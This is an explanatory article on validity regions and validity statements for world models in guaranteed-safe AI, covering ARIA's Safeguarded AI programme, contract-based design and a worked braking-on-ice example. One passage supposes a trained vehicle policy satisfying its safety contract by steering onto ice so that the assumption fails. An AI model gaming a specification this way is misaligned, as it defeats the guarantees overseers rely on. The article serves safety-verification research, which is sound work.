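# Machine-checkable validity statements for world models in guaranteed-safe AI

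## Safety proofs that hold relative to a world model

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for making AI systems safe by mathematical proof. Engineers specify which behaviour is acceptable, model how the system's surroundings respond to its actions, and prove that the system behaves acceptably in the surroundings as modelled. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the approach and defined it formally. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple's affiliation on the paper, has funded a programme on the idea. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed world models with formal guarantees among its research directions and described them as challenging to construct.

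The case for safety proofs begins with the limits of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of release. Even good test results apply only under conditions similar to those tested. If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only in similar traffic. If human drivers start to behave more aggressively around such vehicles, the figure may no longer apply. A proof can cover every case in a mathematical description, including those no tester thought of. But it also holds only under certain conditions, which are easier to overlook because the proof itself is so solid.

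The approach has three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the AI system's actions. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable, often with a limit on the probability of harm. The *verifier* is the program that establishes or checks that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the strongest case, the verifier produces a *proof certificate*, a record of the proof that a small, trusted program can check. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that such a checker would take a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people need to understand only the checker, not the proof or the AI system. When a full proof isn't feasible, the verifier may instead give an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges with more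 computing time.

Without a world model, a verifier can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. For example, it could prove that a controller commands full braking whenever the camera reports an obstacle. Proving that the vehicle then stops in time requires a description of the tyres and road, since stopping distance depends on both.

Machine-learning researchers use "world model" more narrowly, to mean a learned, compressed representation of an environment that a system uses to predict the results of its actions and to plan. A safety proof can use such a model or a set of equations that an engineer wrote by hand. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models, notes that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. The same danger applies to handwritten equations.

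### The formal definition

An appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* turns the three components into mathematics. Let S be a set of world states, A a set of actions and O a set of observations. The definition then has four parts:

- A policy π, which stands for the AI system, takes the sequence of past observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
- A world model is a function m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). Here Δ(O × S) is the collection of all probability distributions over pairs of an observation and a next state, and P(…) means "a set of these". For each state and action, then, the model returns a *set* of distributions over what the system will observe and where the world will go next.
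- A safety specification ψ assigns to each policy and world model a number between 0 and 1.
- A verifier V computes or estimates the number ψ(π, m). Its output is a set of values, for example an interval.

A guaranteed-safe AI system is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ in which the verifier's output for π and m falls in some permissible set.

The model returns a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions, because its makers often do not know the right probabilities. A proof must cover every distribution in the set. Suppose engineers know only that a brake has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each time it is applied. The credal set holds every distribution in that range, so the verifier must use the worst one, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A specification that allows a failure rate of at most 1 in 2,000 is therefore not met, although many distributions in the set would meet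 it. A model with exact probabilities is the special case in which each set has one member.

*Nondeterminism* is uncertainty given as a set of possibilities with no probabilities attached. It differs from randomness, as in a coin toss, where the odds are known. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend nondeterminism for modelling people, because nobody can model them both accurately and intelligibly. The model lists a class of things a pedestrian might do, such as stepping off the kerb, and the verifier must establish safety for each.

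Both ideas have a long history in the study of robust Markov decision processes, models of step-by-step decisions in which the transition probabilities are themselves uncertain. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe them as a game. The agent picks an action, an adversary by convention called "nature" picks the least favourable probabilities that the set allows, and the agent's guarantee is whatever survives nature's choice. The form of the set matters. In one of their examples an agent can choose action *a* or action *b*, and each leads to a certain state with a probability somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. In a variant, the probability under *b* must be exactly twice that under *a*, so nature can no longer choose the two separately. A single function m of the kind defined above gives every state and action its own set and cannot express such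 a link. A road with one unknown but constant friction would become, in such a model, a road whose friction may change at every step, unless the modeller makes friction part of the state. The result is safe but pessimistic. (The less formal definition in the body of the paper also allows a set of whole world models, which would preserve the link.)

The function m returns an answer for every state and action, and neither the function nor the tuple has a separate field to record where those answers are reliable. An answer based on a century of tyre measurements has the same mathematical type as one extrapolated without any data. A modeller can return a very large set where little is known, but the definition does not require it, and a reader who sees a large set cannot tell whether it reflects ignorance or real variety. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) defines its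 uncertain models in almost the same form, except that the function may be undefined for some state-action pairs. An undefined pair means that the action is unavailable in that state, not that a prediction there would be unreliable.

The tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ does not include the real world. The specification and the verifier both take a policy and a model as arguments. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize this gap, and in their informal definition they require the model to cover all the relevant future effects of the system and its environment, if feasible by erring on the side of too many possibilities. The appendix does not turn this requirement into a formal condition.

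### A vehicle on ice

For example, a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s when its sensors detect a stationary obstacle 12 m ahead. Its policy is to brake fully with no reaction delay. The specification requires it to stop before reaching the obstacle.

Under full braking the road can slow a vehicle by at most μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The vehicle's kinetic energy, ½Mv² for a mass M, has to equal the work that friction does over the stopping distance d, which is μMgd. The mass cancels, and

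d = v² / (2μg).

The engineers who built the world model assumed a road with decent grip and declared the model valid for tyre friction of at least 0.6. For every state, the model predicts that full braking slows the vehicle by at least 0.6 × 9.81 ≈ 5.9 m/s². The longest stopping distance the model allows is therefore 10² / (2 × 0.6 × 9.81) ≈ 8.5 m, which is less than 12 m. The policy meets the specification, and any proof checker will confirm it.

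On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the vehicle decelerates at only 2.0 m/s² and needs 25.5 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 7.3 m/s. The proof contains no error, but the model predicts a deceleration of 5.9 m/s² on every road, and the formal definition does not require anyone to compare the road's actual friction with the 0.6 that the model assumes.

| Tyre friction | Actual stopping distance | Friction in the declared range? | Result |
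|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.4 m | yes | stops in time |
| 0.6 | 8.5 m | yes, at the limit | stops in time |
| 0.5 | 10.2 m | no | stops in time |
| 0.2 | 25.5 m | no | hits the obstacle |

At a friction of 0.5 the proof no longer applies, but the vehicle still stops in time, as it does at any friction above about 0.42. Leaving the declared range therefore removes the guarantee without necessarily causing harm, and a system that treats every departure as an emergency will often react when there is no danger.

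### The validity region and the validity statement

The *validity region* of a world model, written D, is the set of states, inputs and conditions in which its makers declare it accurate enough for its use. For the vehicle, D contains every state with a friction of at least 0.6. A *validity statement* is the formal text that declares D and the accuracy claimed inside it. One natural statement is that, for every state in D and every action, the real behaviour lies within the set of distributions the model returns, or within a stated tolerance of that set. Declaring D alone is of little use, because no model is exact and "valid" has no definite meaning without an accuracy claim.

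Simulation engineers came to the same idea and called it a "validity frame". In *Exploring Validity Frames in Practice* (2020), Van Mierlo, Oakes and colleagues use the term for a record of the contexts in which a model gives valid results for chosen properties of a real system. The notion goes back to the "experimental frame" that Bernard Zeigler introduced in the early 1980s. In *Towards an Ontological Framework for Validity Frames* (2023), Mittal, Eslampanah and colleagues still found no precise and general definition of a validity frame. Braun, Steimle and colleagues use "validity domain" for much the same thing in *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024).

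*Reduced-Order Models* (Ghosh, 2026) sets a similar requirement for models used to control physical plant such as power networks and data centres. Each action the model proposes must come with either a prediction whose error has a certified limit or an explicit statement that no such prediction is available. By this test, a less accurate model with a reliable boundary is better than a more accurate one with no boundary. The vehicle's model fails the test because it returns 5.9 m/s² on ice without qualification.

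### Three meanings of "machine-checkable"

"Machine-checkable" can refer to at least three properties of a validity statement, called *membership*, *containment* and *accuracy* here. They differ greatly in how valuable they are and how hard they are to achieve.

Membership means that a program can read the statement and decide whether a given state lies in D. *Validity Frames for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Biglari, Denil and Gomes, 2026) describes a validity frame this way, as a software component that takes the conditions of an experiment and returns true or false, or a degree of trust. For the vehicle, the program is one line that checks whether the friction is at least 0.6, so it returns false for 0.2. But the program needs a friction value as input, and a vehicle on a dark road may have no good way to measure the friction of a surface it has not yet touched.

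Containment means that a program can prove that modelled runs stay in D. The usual proof is by induction. It shows that the run starts in D and that, from any state in D, every next state the model allows is also in D, whatever the policy does. If the vehicle's model holds friction constant, this is trivial, because a run that starts at 0.7 stays at 0.7.

The argument is sound if the model is accurate throughout D, even though it seems circular to rely on the model to show that the system stays where the model is reliable. The real system starts in D, where the model's set of possible next states includes the real one. All of those states lie in D, so the real system is still in D after one step, and the same reasoning covers each later step. The argument therefore depends entirely on the model's accuracy, including its accuracy about friction. Suppose the dry road turns to ice after five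 metres. In the last instant before the ice, the vehicle is still in D, but the model gets the next state wrong because it predicts a friction of 0.7 where the real value will be 0.2. A containment proof cannot reveal this error, because the ice is not in the model.

Membership and containment are questions of logic and computation. Checking them requires only the definition of D, the model, the policy and the description of a state. These are all text, so no one has to observe a road, and anyone who runs the same checker on the same files will get the same answer. A successful check settles the question, but a containment proof can take a great deal of computing, and if the language for writing D is expressive enough, no program can decide membership in every case.

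Accuracy means that a program can establish that the model matches the world in D. A program can contribute to this only by processing observations that someone has made. Van Mierlo and colleagues illustrate this with an electrical resistor, one of the simplest devices. They held the surroundings at 50 °C, applied a series of voltages, measured the current and compared it with what Ohm's law predicts. The law held to within 0.001 amperes from 0 to 48.1 volts, a limit that could not have been derived from Ohm's law alone. Above 48.1 volts, other physical effects became significant. The limit is different at other temperatures, so each temperature required further measurement.

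A program can compare one model with another, but this doesn't establish that either matches the world. *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)* (Biglari and Denil, 2025) automatically computes the region in which a lightweight model of highway traffic leads to the same lane-change decisions as a detailed simulation. The region is exactly defined, but the paper takes the simulation's own range of validity as given, so whether the lightweight model holds for real traffic still depends on whether the simulation does.

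*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sound proof can rest on an inaccurate model. The system it describes explores a video game without being given the rules, writes rules that fit its observations, and proves theorems about them in Lean, a proof assistant whose small kernel checks every step. Each rule has a machine-readable scope, so its checker returns true, false or "not applicable" for any recorded move. The system may not continue exploring while a rule contradicts the record. Pan and colleagues built two levels that cannot be won within the move limit and ran the system three times on each to prove this. Lean accepted the proofs from all six runs, but two runs gave the wrong minimum number of moves needed to win the actual game, 20 instead of 19 and 47 instead of 36.

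In both cases the deduction was valid but a rule was false. In one run, the system missed that the player's block collects fuel by growing onto it. In the other, it attributed a failed shot to limited range when terrain was the cause. Both rules matched every recorded move because none of those moves happened to expose the errors. Someone who already knew the right answer then told the system only that a more efficient win existed. The system went back to the game, found the faulty rules through further interaction, and proved the correct bounds.

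The world Pan and colleagues studied was itself a computer program, so they could search the game exhaustively for the cheapest win. For a different game, they checked one proof against all 52,500 possible transitions among 7,500 configurations. When a world is finite and can be inspected this way, computation can establish whether a model of it is accurate. Roads, power grids and hospitals have no such list of transitions. Learned models of physical systems are even harder to validate. Ghosh finds no accepted method for certifying in advance, query by query, that a neural network's predictions are valid. Older, simpler engineering models carried certificates of this kind.

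## What the guaranteed-safe AI proposals say about where a world model holds

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for something like a validity region in the body of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, though the paper's formal definition has no field for one. They argue that a world model makes its designers' assumptions explicit, and that those assumptions may hold only part of the time. Designers must therefore represent the "domain of applicability" of the model's different pieces and the uncertainty about each piece. The relevant parts of the model should also be open to auditing or run-time monitoring.

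Public oversight is one reason to write down where a world model holds, since nobody can challenge an unstated assumption. In other safety-critical industries, a developer has to state every assumption behind the claim that a system meets its risk limit, and a regulator can challenge any of them. But the paper offers no notation for a domain of applicability and no test of whether a designer has represented one properly.

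The requirement applies to individual pieces because one system may combine models of very different quality. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0, where the assumptions are only implicit in the training data, to level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. A simulator learned from data and opaque to its users is level 1, and a causal model that human experts have fully audited is level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that engineers might reach level 5 for a sensor but not for social phenomena. Models at levels 1 to 4 need a validity region because the proof depends on the model being right, which is not the case at level 5.

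Models that engineers write by hand should have the clearest boundaries, since the engineers know what they assumed. But an accurate model may be impossible to write by hand for some of the systems that most need a clear boundary, such as those that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. Those systems need learned models, whose boundaries are the hardest to draw because many learning methods are prone to being confidently wrong in novel situations.

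The paper briefly calculates how a model's unreliability should weaken a guarantee. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification for n steps relative to the model, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε, whatever happened before. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A vehicle that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. To keep the bound at 99.9% for that hour, ε can be no more than about 1 in 36 million.

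The difficulty is justifying a value for ε. The braking model described earlier is wrong at every step on ice, so a tiny ε is correct only if the vehicle will almost never drive on ice. The value of ε therefore depends on how often the vehicle leaves the validity region, but it doesn't specify where that region ends.

### A rule for physical theories

Dalrymple and colleagues are more specific about level 4, where the world model is a "sound abstraction" of the laws of physics. An abstraction is a coarser model with a translation from detailed states to coarse ones. It is sound if, for every step the detailed model can take, the coarse model allows the corresponding step between the translated states. Whatever a verifier proves safe in the coarse model is then safe in the detailed one.

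Such a check would have caught the error in the braking model, provided the detailed model included ice. The engineers could then repair the coarse model by allowing for weaker braking, or restrict the check to states where friction is at least 0.6. Those states would form a validity region with a machine-checked claim of accuracy relative to the detailed model.

The detailed model also has limits, because physics is unfinished. Still, Dalrymple and colleagues see good reason to think that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains. For example, the effects of quantum gravity appear irrelevant to present AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues would trust a proof relative to those theories if the specification also forbids moving the system outside the domains where the theories are known to be accurate.

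This rule makes the region part of the safety specification. If the original requirement was "no collision", the new one is "no collision, and the run never leaves D". The formal definition needs no new field for this, because a specification may refer to anything the model describes. A policy that would take the system out of D now fails verification, even if it would cause no harm there.

The rule suits boundaries that a policy can stay away from, such as a maximum speed. It works less well for friction. If the model includes the possibility that the road freezes at any moment, a moving vehicle fails the specification however carefully it drives, because freezing can take it out of D. If the model leaves out freezing, the vehicle passes, but the rule doesn't make the proof any more reliable on ice.

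Even perfect knowledge of physical law would not be enough to predict, for example, whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law alone. Dalrymple and colleagues want modellers to infer such facts about starting conditions from data, with conservative allowances for what they don't know.

### ARIA's thesis and calls for proposals

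ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme came closest to a declared region in its treatment of starting conditions. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, proposed a guarantee that for every initial condition in a family I of plausible ones, the probability that the system's trajectory is unsafe is at most p per cent. The full safety specification includes I. In the proposed workflow, the mathematical models of I are kept under version control, and people review every change to them.

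For the vehicle, the set I might contain every combination of a speed up to 10 m/s, an obstacle at least 12 m away and a friction coefficient of at least 0.6. A program could perform the membership check by deciding whether a described situation belongs to I. But I covers only how a deployment begins and includes no claim about the model's accuracy after that.

Dalrymple proposed handling such surprises with an interface that checks at run time whether incoming data are consistent with the model, "especially the propositions claimed about it in a safety proof". The thesis's part on machine learning recommends monitoring the functions of the sensor readings and state estimates that are used in the proof certificate. This narrows the task a good deal. For example, the braking proof uses the claim that full braking slows the vehicle by at least 5.9 m/s², so a monitor has to watch the deceleration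 but can ignore the parts of the model that describe traffic lights. Someone still has to extract the relevant propositions from the proof, and the thesis doesn't explain how.

Dalrymple also planned to begin with applications where the problem would be milder. A suitable area would have a solid scientific consensus, phenomena that people can measure in enough detail, and behaviour not dominated by sensitivity to initial conditions. These criteria favour systems whose models have wide and well-understood validity regions, so success there would be only modest evidence that the approach works where the regions are narrow or unknown.

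In an appendix to the thesis, Dalrymple describes nondeterminism and partiality, two ways for a model to express ignorance, as forms of "epistemic conservatism" that probability cannot replace, mainly because many sets of possibilities have no natural probabilities. For example, suppose engineers know only that the friction coefficient lies between 0.2 and 0.6. If they treat every friction value as equally likely, there is a 50% chance that it is below 0.4. If they treat every stopping distance as equally likely, that chance is 75%. The engineers' knowledge favours neither answer. A nondeterministic model avoids the choice by requiring the proof to cover the whole range.

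In April 2024 ARIA invited mathematicians to work out a language for world models, with up to £3.5 million for the first year. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), asks that the models be able to combine probability, nondeterminism and partiality. When an applicant asked what partiality meant, ARIA explained on its *Safeguarded AI* clarifications page that it meant partial as in "partial function", a function that gives no answer for some inputs. ARIA gave two possible causes, a computation that never finishes and a contradiction. A modeller could also leave a model undefined wherever it is unreliable, but ARIA did not list that use.

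The call also asks for models with several "regimes" and specified transitions between them. A vehicle's model might have one regime for dry road and another for ice, and could switch from the first to the second at any step. The dry-road equations would then apply only in the dry regime, and a proof would have to cover the switch. This improves on a model that ignores ice, but it still doesn't cover every condition. Oil on the road, for example, would fall outside both regimes unless someone thought to add a third.

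The call also covers relations between models. The language could let people state and verify that one model exactly simulates another, is a sound abstraction of it, or differs from it in behaviour by no more than a set amount. The last relation would suit the accuracy part of a validity statement, but only for accuracy relative to another model.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a £14.2 million call for software, turned these ideas into more practical requirements. The software should type-check world models, check proofs in several formats and support run-time monitoring of the data against the model. Type-checking catches a badly formed model, such as one that adds a speed to a distance. The braking model is well formed, so it would pass. The call does not require a declared validity region.

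### The change of course

The programme then changed direction for reasons unrelated to validity regions. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that leading AI models had improved faster than expected. Many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway, so a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning part of the workflow seemed much less valuable. ARIA stopped selecting that team and moved the £18 million set aside for the work to tooling.

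It also widened the purpose of the tools. They were originally meant to control cyber-physical systems, in which software acts on physical processes such as a power grid. The new targets include software, hardware and less formal kinds of knowledge. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency dropped a planned call for cyber-physical applications and prioritised cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser.

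Some validity regions are easier to write and check for software. For a program that translates code from one language to another, Dalrymple and colleagues describe the world model as a set of constraints on the program's inputs plus a list of what an attacker can and can't do. Another program can check the constraints on every input, so nothing they depend on goes unmeasured, as friction can on a dark road. The list of what an attacker can and can't do is harder to write and check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs hadn't modelled.

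*Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis (May 2026), emphasises assumptions more than the first version did. Ammann argues that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. The thesis therefore calls for tools that help auditors find hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples. It keeps run-time monitoring as an additional layer of defence but drops the first version's emphasis on the propositions that a safety proof uses.

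Ammann suggests "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency" for scientific models, such as those of climate, epidemics and economies. The evidence in these fields is mixed and the causes are uncertain, so proving a model correct may not be possible. The thesis doesn't define consistency, which could mean agreement with the data, agreement among models or both. Either would be weaker than correctness. In Pan and colleagues' video-game experiments, for example, two false rules were consistent with every recorded move.

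Validity regions would also help in checking whether models are consistent with each other. Suppose one epidemic model assumes that people behave as usual and another assumes that they stay at home. Their forecasts differ, but they contradict each other only if both models are declared valid under the same conditions. Without declared regions, a program that compares the two can't distinguish a real conflict from a difference in scope.

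### No dedicated format

Neither version of the thesis defines a format for a validity statement, and ARIA did not ask for one in its calls for theory and software. In August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of funded theory projects had 22 entries, 15 active and 7 closed. They include "Event Structures as World Models" and "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics", and none of the 22 titles mentions validity, applicability or scope. Titles are weak evidence of what a project has produced, and some of these teams may have built parts that a validity statement could use. ARIA wants the theory work to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the programme's languages. That document would be the natural place for a validity statement format, but in August 2026 ARIA still described it as an intended output.

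Ammann's reading list includes two more leads. One is CatColab, the Topos Institute's collaborative environment for building formal models, though such an environment doesn't necessarily let users declare where a model holds. The other is a 2026 paper on "assume-guarantee reasoning" by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead one of the funded projects. In this style of proof, each component's guarantee depends on explicit assumptions about its surroundings, which is closer to a validity statement than anything ARIA requested by name.

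For now, engineers who wanted to record that the braking model needs a friction of at least 0.6 would have to use general-purpose constructs. They could put the limit in the family I, leave the model undefined below 0.6, let it return any deceleration when friction is below that limit, or add a second regime for slippery roads. A verifier would treat these four encodings differently, and none would record why the engineers chose it. If the model were undefined at a friction of 0.2, another team's program could not determine whether such a road was impossible, a calculation had failed, or the engineers did not trust their model on ice.

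## The view that the region is an assumption of the proof

A safety proof can include the validity region as an assumption of the theorem. The theorem then has the form "if A holds, the guarantee G holds", where the validity region is part of A. In the braking example, the engineers prove that the vehicle stops in time if the friction is at least 0.6, and they claim nothing about lower values.

This is the usual approach in contract-based design, where each component of a system has a contract stating what must be true of its surroundings and what the component guarantees if those conditions hold. Programmers first wrote such contracts for software, and engineers later extended them to machines that software controls. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli devised a closely related method, assume-guarantee reasoning, to verify large systems one component at a time.

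### What a contract permits

Let M be the set of all conceivable behaviours of a component and its surroundings. In the braking example, one behaviour is a complete record of speed, distance to the obstacle and friction from the moment the brakes go on. A contract is a pair (A, G) of subsets of M. A component with set of behaviours B satisfies the contract if each of its behaviours in A is also in G, that is, if A ∩ B ⊆ G.

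For the vehicle, A contains the behaviours that begin at 10 m/s or less, at least 12 m from the obstacle, with a friction of at least 0.6 throughout. G contains those in which the vehicle stops before the obstacle. If the vehicle slides on ice and crashes, the friction was below 0.6, so that behaviour is not in A and doesn't count as a breach. The same is true if the vehicle accelerates on the ice, because in logic "if A then G" is true whenever A is false.

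*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) makes this permission explicit by using only "saturated" contracts. Saturating a contract replaces G with G ∪ (M \ A), which adds every behaviour outside A to the guarantee. The same components satisfy the contract before and after, so the original contract already allowed anything outside A. The permission is intentional, because a supplier can't be responsible for conditions that nobody asked the component to handle.

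The permission lets a component satisfy its contract by making A false. Contract theory has a rule against this. As Braun and colleagues explain, a contract is "compatible" only if its assumption places no constraint on the variables that the component controls. Friction can go into A because the vehicle doesn't control it. The vehicle does control its speed, so engineers may assume a speed limit at the start but must prove that the vehicle respects it afterwards. A validity region often mixes both kinds of condition, and only those on the surroundings are proper assumptions.

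The rule works less well for a system that can choose its surroundings. A vehicle that picks its own route also picks its road surface. If engineers trained its policy to satisfy "if the friction stays at or above 0.6, there is no collision", then a policy that steered onto ice would satisfy the requirement even if the vehicle crashed.

In a safety proof based on a world model, the assumption must also connect the model to the world. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express this connection as a formula. Let m be the model, x the data and other materials that engineers used at design time, w the real system and e its environment. With ⊨ for "satisfies",

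(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ ((w, e, m, x) ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

Here Ĝ is a guarantee about the model and G is the corresponding guarantee about the real system. A verifier can establish Ĝ by computation, but it can't establish A this way because A also refers to the real road. In the braking example, A requires that the friction is at least 0.6 and that the real vehicle slows as fast as the model predicts whenever the friction is in that range. The second requirement is the accuracy claim of a validity statement.

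### ARIA's certificate formula

ARIA's 2024 thesis describes the safety proofs it wants in a form very close to a contract. In the typical property that ARIA wants a proof certificate to establish, a precondition A holds at time t₀, and the probability that a postcondition B holds at time t₁ then lies within a certain range:

for all θ in Θ, P( B(x(t₁(θ)), θ) | A(x(t₀(θ)), θ) ) ∈ [l(θ), u(θ)].

Here x(t) is the state of some part of the system at time t. The times and the limits l and u may depend on a parameter θ, such as the vehicle's load. For the vehicle, A could be that the friction is at least 0.6 when braking begins, and B that the vehicle is standing still short of the obstacle two seconds later.

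The vertical bar means "given that", so the probability applies only to runs in which A was true at t₀. Suppose the certificate establishes a probability of at least 99.9%, and the friction is at least 0.6 at the start of 90% of braking manoeuvres. The certificate provides no lower bound for the other 10%, so the probability of stopping in time over all manoeuvres is guaranteed only to be at least 0.9 × 0.999, or 89.9%.

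The precondition also covers only a single moment and doesn't require the system to stay in the validity region between t₀ and t₁. On the earlier road that turns from dry to icy after five metres, the friction is 0.7 when braking begins, so the precondition holds. The vehicle slows from 10 to 5.6 m/s on the dry stretch. On ice with a friction of 0.2, it needs another 8.0 m to stop, but only 7 m remain, so it hits the obstacle at about 2 m/s. The certificate is still correct relative to a model with constant friction.

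Engineers could instead make A a condition on the whole run. The 2026 version of the thesis points in this direction, since ARIA now describes specifications as probabilistic claims in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until" that can express conditions like "if the friction is always at least 0.6". This closes the gap in the theorem, but when the vehicle starts to brake, nobody knows whether the condition will hold. A precondition on the starting state is weaker, but a program with the necessary measurements can check it before the system acts, and nothing the policy does later can make it false. The alternative is to prove that the run stays in the region instead of assuming it.

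### What a validity statement contains

Contract theory doesn't specify what belongs in A. For simulation models, Van Acker and colleagues proposed an answer in 2021 by formalising the validity frame as a structure with eight parts. Biglari and Denil (2023), in *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames*, described the parts and applied them to a car that decides when to change lanes. The table adds what each part might contain for the braking model.

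| Part of the frame | Meaning | Possible entry for the braking model |
|---|---|---|
| Model structure | the model's components and their relationships | the equation for speed under constant deceleration |
| Modelled properties | the quantities about which the model gives answers | speed, stopping distance |
| Influencing factors | properties of the surroundings that the model doesn't control but that affect its behaviour or validity | friction, slope of the road |
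| Two mappings | links from the properties and the factors to the model's implementation | friction corresponds to μ in the equation |
| Execution specification | the simulator or hardware on which the model runs | the vehicle's on-board computer |
| Model validity | how well the model reflects the real system | real deceleration of at least 0.6g within the stated range |
| Validation activities | tests that confirm or refute the model's behaviour | braking tests on surfaces of known friction |

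The influencing factors are the easiest part to get wrong. In Biglari and Denil's case, the important one was the indicator light of the car in front. They had two models that needed little compute, one with acceleration and one without, and both assumed that other cars keep to their lanes. A third model also simulated the other cars' lane changes and needed much more compute. When the car in front wasn't signalling, a low-compute model was valid, and the simulated car decided to change lanes. When the light was blinking, only the third model was valid, and the simulated car stayed in its lane. A program could choose between the models because a blinking light is easy to observe. Biglari and Denil took the frames as given and left open how to construct them.

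The braking example also leaves out a factor, slope, because the equation d = v²/(2μg) assumes a level road. On a 20% downhill gradient with a friction coefficient of 0.6, the vehicle decelerates at only 3.8 m/s² and needs 13.0 m to stop. It would hit the obstacle even though its speed and the friction were both within the declared limits. If the list of factors doesn't include slope, the validity region contains roads on which the model is wrong.

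More recently, *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) encodes a simulation task in six machine-readable fields: the domain, the governing equations, the boundary conditions, the initial conditions, the quantities to compute and the tolerance. One AI agent writes this specification from a request in ordinary language. A "Judge Agent" then checks that the problem has a unique and stable solution, that the numerical method converges to it, and that the error has a computable bound. Another agent writes and runs the simulation code. Across 134 test cases, the checks cut the share of wrong results that looked plausible from 42% to 1.5%. In one medical imaging task, the code written without the checks assumed that the scanner's views covered 360° instead of 180°, which produced an image with doubled edges.

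The domain in Yang's format, however, is the space on which the program solves the equations, such as a grid of 128 × 128 pixels or a section of a channel, and not a validity region. For the braking model, the domain might be 12 m of road, with a deceleration of 0.6g in the equations. This task is well posed and easy to solve accurately, so it should pass all the checks, but the result would be wrong on ice. Yang notes that the error bounds hold only if the specification is correct. To serve as a validity statement, the format would need a seventh field for the conditions under which the equations describe the real system.

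### The vehicle's statement and the checks on it

For the braking model, let v be the speed in m/s, μ the friction and σ the downhill gradient of the road, which is zero or negative if the road is level or climbs. The validity region is

D = { (v, μ, σ) : 0 < v ≤ 10, μ ≥ 0.6, σ ≤ 0 }.

If a(t) is the real deceleration at time t under full braking, the validity statement is

for all t, (v(t), μ(t), σ(t)) ∈ D ⇒ a(t) ≥ 0.6g.

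The safety theorem assumes that this validity statement is true. It also assumes that v(0) ≤ 10, that x(0) ≥ 12, where x(t) is the distance to the obstacle, and that μ(t) ≥ 0.6 and σ(t) ≤ 0 until the vehicle stops. Under these assumptions, x(t) > 0 at all times. The theorem assumes the speed limit only at the start, because braking keeps the speed below 10 m/s from then on.

A program can check several things about these formulas without road data. It can confirm that D is not empty by finding one member, such as a speed of 10 m/s and a friction of 0.6 on a level road. This check catches a dangerous kind of mistake. Suppose an engineer adds an upper limit of 1.0 for the friction but mistypes it as 0.1. No number is both at least 0.6 and at most 0.1, so D is empty and the conditions of the safety theorem can never all hold. The theorem is then trivially true, even for a vehicle without brakes,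 and a proof checker would correctly accept it.

The membership check works as before, except that the program now needs the speed and the slope as well as the friction.

The most useful check is whether one component's guarantee implies the next component's assumption. Suppose a sensor on the vehicle estimates the friction of the road ahead with a guaranteed error of at most 0.05. If the controller allows a speed of 10 m/s only when the estimate is at least 0.65, then the true friction is at least 0.6, which is what the braking model requires. These are linear inequalities, so a standard solver can always decide whether the implication holds. If the controller's threshold were 0.6, the solver would find a counterexample, such as an estimate of 0.6 on a road with a true friction of 0.55.

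### Composing regions

A proof about a large system has to combine the regions of many models. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* gives the standard rule for saturated contracts (A₁, G₁), …, (Aₙ, Gₙ). The guarantee of the whole is the intersection of the separate guarantees,

G = G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ,

and its assumption is

A = (A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ) ∪ (M \ G).

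The second formula adds the behaviours outside G to A so that the outside world need not meet any assumption that the components already fulfil for one another. These behaviours cannot occur if all the components satisfy their contracts, so adding them does no harm and does not make the system rely on broken guarantees. In the example above, the controller assumes enough friction, and the sensor and the threshold together fulfil that assumption. The outside world only has to provide whatever the sensor itself needs, perhaps a clean lens.

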